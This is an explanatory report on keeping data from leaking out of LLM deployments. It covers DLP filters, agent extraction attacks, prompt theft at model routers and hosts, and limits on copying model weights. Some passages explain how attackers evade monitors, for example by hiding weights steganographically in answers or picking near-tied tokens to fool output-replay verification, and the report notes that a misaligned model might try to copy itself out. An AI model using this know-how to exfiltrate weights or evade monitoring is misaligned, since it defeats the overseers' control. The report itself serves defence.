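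For *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), researchers followed links that companies had sent by text message and used a language model to search 14,104 data files behind them for personal information. The model flagged 1,958 files, of which human reviewers confirmed 148, or 7.6%. On screenshots of the same services, 29% of the flags were correct. Most of the false alarms were public information, such as a company's own phone number, which the model had been instructed to ignore. Checking the flags against an exact list of the company's public contact details would have removed many of these false alarms with almost no extra effort.

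Hsu and Berlin set their detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which is much stricter than most published tests. But that rate applies separately to each of 12 data types, so if the errors fall on different messages, up to 1.2% of harmless traffic triggers an alarm. They suggest scanning everything with the detector first, then running a more resource-intensive check on whatever it flags. The detector takes about 20 milliseconds per message, which a user waiting for a language model won't notice.

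### Where to check and what to do with a match

The harness can inspect the support agent's text at several points. It can block a message, mask the sensitive part, replace that part with a placeholder, or send an alert and let the message through.

| Inspection point | What to look for | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt goes to the model provider | Secrets; personal data the task doesn't need | Block secrets; replace personal data with placeholders |
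| Before a tool call | Another customer's data in a reply or ticket update | Block, and ask an employee |
| Before display to a user | Data this reader shouldn't see | Mask |
| Before storage in logs | Secrets and full account numbers | Mask, and alert the security team |

Outputs need a check before each tool call as well as before display, because a tool can send data out without showing it to anyone. If the product displays or stores the model's reasoning, the filter has to cover that too. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) studies leaks of personal data in such reasoning. Log checks come too late to stop a leak, but they can use slow detectors and cover the whole conversation. Alerts should give the secret's location but omit the secret itself, so that they don't leak it again.

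Blocking is appropriate when a match is nearly certain, such as a key with a known prefix. When a match is doubtful, a milder action makes false alarms less disruptive. Microsoft lets administrators choose whether Copilot refuses a sensitive prompt or only keeps it out of web searches, in which case Copilot can still answer from internal files.

With placeholders, the harness sends the provider "CUSTOMER_1" instead of the customer's name, keeps the real name in a table, and restores it in the reply. If the harness restores the values before it removes outside images and links, an attacker can get the model to write a placeholder into an image's address, and the harness will fill in the real data. The harness should remove outside images and links first, then restore only the values that the recipient may see.

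Masking can also remove information the model needs. The customer's invoice export fails because of a date in the wrong format, and a filter that masks dates would hide the fault. Realistic substitutes, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) compares with Presidio's usual placeholders, could also hide it if the new date is correctly formatted. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that even advanced models are poor at judging which personal details a question requires, so a model left to decide what to mask may remove the wrong ones. For a narrow job like this one, an engineer can list the needed fields by hand.

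### Answers that arrive a few words at a time

Most chat products, like Copilot, stream their answers, so a data loss prevention (DLP) filter can act too late, as Copilot's image protection did in SearchLeak. By the time the filter recognises a 16-digit card number, the reader may have seen the first 15 digits and can calculate the last one with the Luhn formula.

The filter therefore has to hold back some text. A card number with spaces takes 19 characters, so a slightly longer buffer is enough to match the pattern alone. Checking the context requires a larger buffer, because the words that identify a number may come after it ("... is the card I paid with"). The filter should also recheck the end of the previous piece with each new one, or it will miss a number split between them.

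A language-model judge may need the complete answer, since a first paragraph that is harmless alone can reveal sensitive information when read with the third. A reasonable compromise is to stream answers in sessions that haven't read private data and, in sessions that have, hold each answer until it is complete and checked. The support agent doesn't have this problem because nobody watches it write an email, so the harness can check the finished draft.

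### Paraphrase, encoding and many small questions

Someone can disguise data to get it past a filter. Spelling out the digits of an account number defeats pattern matching, as does any encoding that the filter doesn't decode first. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 7% of disguised items and 2% of those given only in part. Language models detected the partial items more reliably. A filter can decode common encodings and check the result, but an attacker can combine encodings or invent a new one.

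Ordinary, undisguised answers can also leak most of a database. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that asked agents normal-looking questions and used each answer to choose the next question. The program saw only the agents' final answers. Across six datasets, it recovered an average of 74% of the records behind the target tool after 200 questions.

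The team then added a filter that checked each answer for overlap with the tool's source text. This reduced the leakage but didn't stop it, because the agents paraphrased the records or gave only parts of them, and the attacking program assembled the facts from many answers. A model that screened incoming questions for bad intent had a similar weakness, because each question looked innocent by itself. Of the general defences, instructing the agent to refuse such requests helped most, but the program still recovered 42% of the records in an email dataset, down from 59%.

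In tests with different amounts of data, the program covered a smaller share of a source once it held 700 records or more, because 200 questions can reach only a limited number of records. A company can therefore limit how many different records one user's questions may draw on in a day, which works however the answers are worded. The support agent's customers can already reach only their own account, but a shared collection of past tickets would need such a limit.

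Small disclosures can identify a person when combined. A customer's town, job and country of birth may each be harmless, but a town of 20,000 may have ten dentists and only one from Norway. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues via Entity-Aware Evidence Accumulation* (Lee, Park and Son) proposes adding up such details over a conversation instead of judging each message alone. A filter that does this has to store what people have disclosed, which creates more personal data to protect.

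### Canary documents at an AI service's intake

All these checks run on systems the company controls. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account at home bypasses them, as does a thief who has already copied the files. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the check to the AI service. The company hides an identifier in a document's text, and the service looks for it before passing the document to the model. If the service finds an identifier, it blocks or reports the upload.

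The company can hide the identifier in real documents using unusual spaces, invisible characters, or non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones. It can also plant fake documents written by a small language model, whose word choices carry the identifier. The identifier is part of the text, so it can survive copying and pasting.

In the team's tests, the service recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and after routine clean-up of the text. The fake documents with both kinds of mark still worked 97% of the time when someone tried to remove the marks. Combining the marks in a way that made one disrupt another cut this rate to zero. The filter also stopped a simulated ransomware program before it encrypted any files. The program used a language model to study stolen files.

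The tests produced no false alarms, because the service verifies each identifier cryptographically and ordinary text won't contain a valid one by chance. This avoids the base-rate problem. But completely rewriting the document or retyping it from a photograph would presumably destroy the mark.

The larger obstacle is that the AI provider has to run the filter. One version uses a shared key, which each provider would have to keep safe. Another uses public keys, so a provider can check identifiers without being able to create them. This version seems more realistic when many companies and providers are involved. Neither version helps against a thief who runs an open model on their own computer. Until providers take part, a company can use ordinary canaries such as fake customer records, but those raise an alarm only when someone uses them.

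## Checking what model providers and resellers do with prompts

A filter can reduce what the support agent sends out, but the model still needs the rest of the prompt in readable form. The company that runs the model can therefore read it, and so can every company that passes it along. The customer often has a contract with only the first company that receives the prompt.

### From the harness to the model

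Suppose the accounting-software company wants a cheaper model and signs up with OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models with a single API key. OpenRouter is a router, which means it chooses a company to handle each request and forwards the prompt to it. That company may be a host, which runs models on its own computers, or a reseller, which sells access to models running on another company's computers.

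| Company | What it can read | What it might store |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The whole prompt and response | Request logs |
| Reseller | The whole prompt and response | Request logs |
| Host | The whole prompt and response | Abuse-monitoring records, samples for testing |
| Model developer | Nothing if the host runs its own copy of the model; everything if the host forwards the request | The same as a host |

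A model's name identifies who trained it but not who runs it. Many developers publish their model files, and a host that has the files can run the model without sending the developer anything. The customer usually can't tell whether the host sends prompts to the developer.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. The researchers sent Amazon cloud keys through them as canaries, and 17 of the free routers later touched those keys. One router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after receiving its private key. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls. In one case the changes started only after 50 requests, so a short trial would not have revealed them.

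The researchers also set up badly secured relays to see who would use them. Strangers found the relays and added them to working routes, which then carried about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 99 leaked credentials. The developers behind those sessions presumably didn't know about the relays, because a customer configures only the first router and can't see what comes after it.

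### What zero data retention leaves out

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that providers commonly store prompts to run the service, train models or watch for abuse, and keep them for anywhere from days to indefinitely. A provider that promises not to train on a customer's prompts may still keep them for a month, during which an intruder can steal them.

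The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that OpenAI doesn't train its models on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. Eligible API customers can get zero data retention, which keeps OpenAI's staff from reviewing their prompts or responses. Automated systems still check each interaction for abuse.

Checking interactions one at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions. The records stay on the customer's own systems or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's software scans the records, and its staff see only a signal that gives the type of activity. However, this creates an archive of prompts that someone has to protect. OpenAI has said little about how it will handle false alarms.

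Anthropic plans to keep the data itself, with a required 30-day retention period for its most capable models. In a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, the company says it expects the decision to be unpopular and possibly bad for business. It gives the same reason as OpenAI, which is that some attacks span several requests. According to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 doesn't qualify for zero data retention, and customers who use it have to accept logging and human review. A company that negotiated zero data retention can therefore lose it by switching to a more capable model.

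Before relying on a zero-retention promise, a buyer should look for these exceptions:

- models that don't qualify
- automated abuse checks, which read every prompt even if they store none
- archives kept under the customer's control so that the provider can scan them
- account details, such as names and email addresses, which the provider and its suppliers keep
- pieces of a prompt, such as links, that a security system copies out and stores
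- other companies on the route, which may not have made the same promise

### Two million prompts, each with its own secrets

Customers can't tell from a contract whether a supplier keeps these promises. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested many suppliers between July and November 2026. Moore's team sent nearly two million requests containing canaries to AI services and waited to see whether anyone used the canaries. Dragos published the results on 19 November.

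Each request carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon account, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, adds that the planted secrets included links to private code repositories. Moore sent each secret in only one request, to one provider.

If someone uses such a secret, the prompt must have leaked somewhere along the request's route, but the secret alone isn't enough to identify which company leaked it. To narrow this down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. If only the secrets sent through one reseller are used, and the other routes end at the same host, that reseller is the likely source.

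This comparison works only if the researchers know the routes. Dragos worked them out partly from which systems fetched images and partly from nested error messages, which can reveal the company behind the one that passed them along. It mapped about 2,000 routes this way, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify.

### Stolen keys at three hosts

The team found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting companies. In the largest case, attackers stole about 200 Amazon keys in the second half of October and tested some of them within hours. They looked for stored files and more credentials, tried to switch on AI models in the victim's name, and added user accounts so they could get back in. In total, they used the stolen keys to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. In November the attackers were also using ARTEX.

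Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had refused before the model ran. Moore concludes that the attackers were copying prompts at the point where the prompts entered the host's systems. Zero data retention can't prevent this, because it limits only what the host stores, and the attackers make their own copies.

None of the three hosts knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. That is hard to doubt, since the test prompts were sent alongside ordinary traffic. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July.

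Several resellers that offered model access through a marketplace could read and keep prompts using the marketplace's standard logging features. Moore concludes that some of these resellers passed prompts to people who then tried the test credentials. A customer who picked the cheapest offer for a well-known model may have sent data to one of these resellers without knowing the reseller existed.

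### Links that MiniMax's systems opened

The results for privacy settings mostly concern one Chinese developer, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax. Its systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. If the settings had worked, that share should have been close to zero. (The higher figure doesn't mean that asking for privacy made things worse, because the marked requests may have taken different routes.)

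The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story, explains why Moore blames MiniMax and not the companies in between. The visits to the links came from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after the requests, whichever provider had received the request. They happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves.

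MiniMax replied that a security system had collected links from prompts, stored them, and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it hadn't kept full conversations, had deleted the links, and the activity had stopped. This could well explain the visits from Singapore, although a threat check that runs two days late offers little protection. It would also mean that the system stored the part of the prompt that could do the most harm, since a private sharing link can grant access just as a password does.

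The explanation doesn't cover everything Moore found. One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service. The Sentinel's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes, 24 days after Dragos had sent it through a US-based provider. An engineer may have been asking colleagues about an odd log entry, but people with no legitimate reason to see the customer's prompt were still reading part of it.

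After the link visits stopped on 22 October, Dragos also detected attempts to download private code repositories named in MiniMax requests. It couldn't determine who made the attempts or whether any succeeded. MiniMax's public statement addressed neither the chat nor the download attempts.

### What an unused canary can't prove

The use of a canary proves that the text reached someone or something that shouldn't have acted on it, because nobody could guess a secret that existed in a single prompt. It doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, since a program may have opened the link, and it doesn't identify the thief.

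An unused canary proves much less than a used one. A host could store every prompt for ten years, against its own terms, and never trigger an alarm as long as nobody tried the keys. A thief who wanted source code or contracts might ignore them. Even a thief who wants keys may not try them all. If a thief tries each stolen key with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n stolen canaries go unused is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5%, that chance is 60% for ten canaries and 8% for 50. Dragos sent enough requests to catch a careless thief, but a company that plants only a handful of canaries learns very little if none are used.

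The results also can't be used to estimate a leak rate for the whole industry. Moore's sample leaned towards models bought through routers and resellers, where a prompt passes through more companies, and the two-thirds figure applies only to marked requests for one developer's models. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly notes that the study doesn't show that every provider discloses conversations. The study also doesn't rule out disclosure by the large providers that sell directly.

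Privacy settings are still worth turning on. *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, describes a break-in at Cursor in October 2026. The attackers obtained old records of agents' work, found credentials in them, and used those to get further into the company's systems. The affected records came from sessions with privacy mode off.

### Responses from OpenRouter and the hosts

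OpenRouter removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (addresses that each serve a model from a particular provider), some of them as a precaution. It found no evidence of a breach in its own systems. An endpoint now has to pass validation before it gets the label back, and OpenRouter has adopted Dragos's method to check where providers send requests. Adopting this method is the most useful of the responses because it relies on repeated testing instead of a supplier's word.

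The identities of the three providers that OpenRouter removed are less certain than most headlines suggest. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* says the security news site BleepingComputer names the same three. But Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three named companies published disclosures, and each had lost control of prompts in a different way.

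Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts to test its software and stored them in a private repository. An AI coding agent then committed a credential for that repository to public code on GitHub. 一色 reports that an automatic scan caught the mistake and Together reversed the commit, but someone had already taken the credential and downloaded samples from June and July. The thief searched the samples for secrets and tested five, all of which were a security company's decoys.

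Together now checks every proposed code change for credentials and makes zero data retention the default for new accounts. It hasn't said how long the credential was exposed or how many customers the theft affected. Scanning for keys didn't prevent the theft because the thief acted faster, but the stolen credential would have been far less useful to the thief if Together hadn't kept the samples.

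An attacker broke into a Phala server that was handling requests for one of DeepSeek's models on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November. The dates fit Dragos's largest theft, but that doesn't prove it was the same break-in. Phala offers the same model with attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software that handled a request (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, 2026). Customers benefit only if their own software checks that evidence. It isn't clear whether the compromised server was part of this protected service.

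Novita reported a routing mistake, not a break-in. The mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November. So even if these are the three companies that OpenRouter removed, they aren't simply the three hosts where Dragos found signs of intruders.

Atlas Cloud, a US company, had sent requests to MiniMax on purpose. It chose MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that customers' data wouldn't be processed in China, but people outside Singapore may still be able to read data stored there. Atlas Cloud has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they submitted as potentially exposed. Those customers should revoke the secrets.

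### Choosing who gets to read the prompts

Moore points out that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", meaning the first service that receives the prompt. A company can send its prompts through fewer services, choose which services handle them, or include less data in them.

| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with a major provider | Routers and resellers | The provider's retention rules, abuse checks and suppliers |
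| Router with a pinned provider | The default pool of hosts | The router, and any forwarding by the chosen host |
| Filtering before sending | Secrets in known formats, and fields the task doesn't need | Everything the model does need |
| Self-hosting | Outside companies that could read prompts | The cost, and all the work of securing the servers |

A customer who contracts directly with a model provider has one set of terms to read and one company to hold responsible, but the provider's suppliers may also hold customer data. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that in November 2025 an attacker stole data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics firm. OpenAI said that the theft exposed no prompts or keys, but it did expose names, email addresses and rough locations, which are enough to write a convincing phishing email. OpenAI stopped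 using Mixpanel after the breach.

Pinning means telling the router to use only a named provider, which stops the router from sending prompts to unknown resellers. The company should also turn off any automatic switch to another provider when the pinned one is busy. Pinning wouldn't have helped Novita's customers, who could have pinned Novita and still had their prompts forwarded to MiniMax. The company should therefore also use canaries on the pinned route.

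Some routers and providers offer to remove secrets from prompts, but they can do so only after receiving the secrets. The harness should therefore filter prompts before sending them. It should also remove private sharing links, because a filter that recognises only key formats would have missed the links that MiniMax's systems opened.

Moore recommends self-hosting where possible, because no outside company then needs to see the prompts. This is sound advice for a company that can run servers well, but many evidently can't. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI* (2026) found many AI services open to anyone on the internet because the software doesn't require a login by default. One exposed a user's complete chat history.

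Running only the gateway carries similar risks. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an intruder mining cryptocurrency in June 2026 on a server that was apparently a company's own LiteLLM gateway to Amazon's models. Darktrace sells software that detects such activity. An intruder who can run a mining program on a gateway could probably also read the prompts passing through it.

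Attackers can also redirect prompts to a server they control. 一色 describes a case, found by the internet-monitoring company Infrawatch, in which someone took over coding agents whose control panels were open to the internet and pointed them at a fake model service. Everything the agents read and wrote then passed through the attacker's server, which collected 77 credentials. The setting that holds the model's address needs the same protection as a password, and the harness's allowlist should block any other address.

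A direct contract is probably the best choice for the support agent. The agent doesn't need the most capable model to read an email about a failed export, so the company can pick one that qualifies for zero data retention. The company should ask the provider which other companies receive prompts and add a row for each to the exit register.

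## Slowing the copying of model weights

The provider that runs the support agent's model has to protect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The accounting-software company needn't worry about its weights being copied unless it trains a model itself, because anyone can already download the weights of an openly published model.

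A company can't revoke a copied set of weights as it can a leaked key. The thief also runs the copy without the provider's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the reason for guarding weights so closely. Someone trying to build a biological weapon could question a stolen model for months without monitoring or filters.

Weights are also far larger than a key or a customer record, which helps the defender because they take longer to copy. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), each stored in one byte. Its weights total 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

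A limit on outgoing volume therefore gives the provider time to notice a theft, even if the attacker has found a destination that the allowlist permits. It gives almost no protection to smaller data. If the customer's year of invoices comes to a megabyte, the attacker can send it out in eight seconds at the slower speed.

### What shortens the 93 days

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Providers already compress models to run them cheaply, but those models still have to answer quickly. A thief can compress the weights more heavily and do extensive repairs before using the copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, replaced groups of weights with the closest match from a small table of patterns, then retrained the damaged model on ordinary text.

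They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the one-terabyte model would be about one-seventh the size, and copying it would take 13 days instead of 93.

This may not work as well on large models. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, although it got only a twentieth of the retraining. Brown and colleagues think larger models compress better, and they found that one with 70 billion parameters kept its numbers nearly intact at 0.1 bits each. But they didn't test whether that model could still do anything useful.

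Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem because the provider can't set the limit below what its customers need. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 3 terabytes daily. An attacker who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in eight hours.

The provider can make this harder by checking that everything leaving its servers looks like an ordinary answer. The attacker then has to hide the weights inside answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through accounts they control. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this takes:

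days = M / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the weights in bits after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume at most 200,000 accounts and a share of one-tenth. With those values, the one-terabyte model would take this long to steal:

| What each account receives per day | One byte per parameter | 1.15 bits per parameter |
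|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| Text and one image | 33 days | 5 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1 hour | 9 minutes |

Image and sound output makes far more difference than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and producing images and sound on separate machines.

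Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. A thief using only text would then have a 19% chance of finishing the full copy unnoticed, or a 79% chance of finishing the compressed copy. They concede that these percentages are shaky, because a thief who sends more data each day should be easier to catch.

A limit on each server isn't enough if the attacker controls many servers. If 100 servers each send 1 megabit per second, copying the weights takes 22 hours again instead of 93 days, so the provider has to limit the combined rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way around the limit. An attacker could copy an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then steal only the decryption key from the main one. The key is so small that no volume limit would stop the theft.

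Changing the weights doesn't seem to slow a thief much. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress and gained only 3–10%. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where a copy came from, which can help trace a theft but can't delay it. The mark survived further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

### Anthropic's limits and RAND's security levels

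Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These controls restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and unusual volume can lead to a block. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties.

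Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, which implies they weren't low enough yet. Setting the limits had already been useful, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection.

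Other controls make the weights harder to reach. To get temporary access, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A model that tried to copy itself out would presumably face some of the same barriers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists weight security as one of the measures for blocking harmful actions by a misaligned model.

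In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits, which restrict outbound data, first in a list of ten notable controls. It claimed only that they make copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect. The report says the protections aren't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders" or states with novel attack methods. The insider category covers anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This is a large exception, even with a requirement for a second person's approval, because these employees are the best placed to steal the weights.

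A common way to compare such protections comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published its report on securing weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop:

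| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state-level organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations, in their top-priority operations |

ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different scales. Both are meant largely to stop criminals, but Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes more insiders from the threats it covers. Rinberg and colleagues present their work on hidden data as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5. That placement seems right, since few criminals would spend months hiding weights in chatbot answers. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of requirements for the top level.

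A volume limit protects only the weights, because a thief can carry a valuable training method out in a few pages. RAND points out in a later report that a company can keep weights in one place, whereas the know-how for training a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

### Replaying answers to find hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model produced the answers that leave the server. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a program then picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. If an attacker has changed some tokens to encode the weights, the two outputs will differ.

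The check has four steps:

1. The system that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers and recalculates them.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest run with that seed would be to produce it.
4. Security staff investigate answers with suspicious scores.

The verification server can process a finished answer in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating it. It also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

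Even without tampering, repeated runs of a model don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on their workload. In experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one possible value, and an attacker can hide data by choosing among them.

The team tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, it cut the information an attacker could send unnoticed to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out as much data each day as its model contains, stealing the model would take over 200 days instead of one.

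This estimate is cautious in assuming that the attacker fully uses every token the check would accept. But it also assumes that, without the check, the attacker could use all the outgoing traffic. If the attacker could hide data in only a tenth of that traffic, as Brown and colleagues assume, the check would slow the theft by a factor closer to 20.

The false-positive rate is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The rate applies to each token, so if errors are independent, about 5% of harmless 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at 0.01%, and about 99% would at 1%.

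The method also depends on several conditions:

- The attacker hasn't compromised the verification server.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker can't choose the seeds, since the choice of seed could itself carry data.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of answers.

An attacker who has taken over the provider's servers may well be able to break some of these. The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. Some versions would give the attacker more room to hide data.

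Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that the 2025 scoring rule makes a poor alarm by itself. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper. The three researchers set the alarm to go off at the first token the rule rated "dangerous" and tested it on simulated runs of 250 answers from four open models. The alarm missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed and went off in every harmless run.

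The attacker escaped detection by using only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the rule never rates as worse than "suspicious". Harmless rounding differences sometimes involved a lower-ranked token, which the rule rated as dangerous. However, Rinberg and colleagues had let each provider decide how to combine the scores.

The replacement test collects evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1, which rises when answers contain unexplained differences more often than honest ones do and falls when they don't. The alarm goes off at 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1% however long the test runs, provided the traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up. The test caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

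Attackers who know the seed can do better by changing tokens only where two choices are almost tied. The test caught all such attacks on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but on another it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits.

The method could greatly slow the theft of weights but would do very little to protect a password on the same server. At 0.030 bits per token, copying the compressed one-terabyte model would take about 38 trillion tokens, or around 80 years with 200,000 accounts each receiving ten pages a day. A random 40-character key holds only 240 bits, so copying it would take 8,000 tokens, or 16 answers of 500 tokens each.

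### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat much of the research on output verification, because the 2025 code and the models are public. But neither the May 2025 report nor the February 2026 one gives the actual limit that protects Anthropic's own weights, so outsiders can't tell how long copying them would take.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it. But outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that the limit covers every route and that staff respond to alerts. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. The blog rud.is (2026), in a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, points out that the company's offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters.

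The cloud companies that host the models are another uncertainty. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the computers they run on, and that Anthropic probably can't keep out corporate spies at the companies that own those computers. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. Its published examples of these controls include audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits, though the list may be incomplete.

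Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's early plans for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, but the 2025 report doesn't include their findings on the bandwidth limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules for redacting risk reports and having outsiders review them.

Such a review can be critical. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared unpublished material, and METR still concluded that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. That review covered a different risk, but a reviewer with similar access could test the egress limits directly by sending a terabyte of random data out of the protected environment and measuring how long it takes someone to stop the transfer. Anthropic could then publish the result without revealing the limit.

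## What auditors ask for and what counts as evidence

Most customers can't test their suppliers with canaries as Dragos did, so they ask for an auditor's report. A customer of the accounting-software company may want proof that the support agent can't leak her invoices, and the company wants similar proof from its model provider.

### Attestations, certificates and penetration tests

A control is well designed if it would stop a leak when working as intended. It operates effectively if it worked throughout a stated period. Microsoft's rule for keeping confidential emails out of Copilot probably looked well designed, but it didn't keep working.

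In an attestation, an independent accountant gives a formal opinion on a company's controls. The best-known kind is SOC 2, which uses criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. Only licensed independent accountants do this work, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* explains that the criteria are used to evaluate both the design and operation of controls. A Type 1 report covers only design, and a Type 2 report also covers operation.

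In a certification, a certifying body confirms that an organisation meets a published standard. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break in.

| What the customer receives | What the customer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An accountant found the described controls suitable on one date | Whether they worked the next day |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The accountant also tested them over a period, often three to twelve months, and listed any failures found | Anything outside the described system or the tested samples |
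| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a process for managing its AI systems | Whether a particular leak is blocked |
| Penetration test report | Testers with a certain amount of time and skill did or didn't get through | What a more patient attacker would find |

Of these, only the penetration test has to involve someone trying to steal data. The customer learns much more if the testers succeed, because that proves a control fails.

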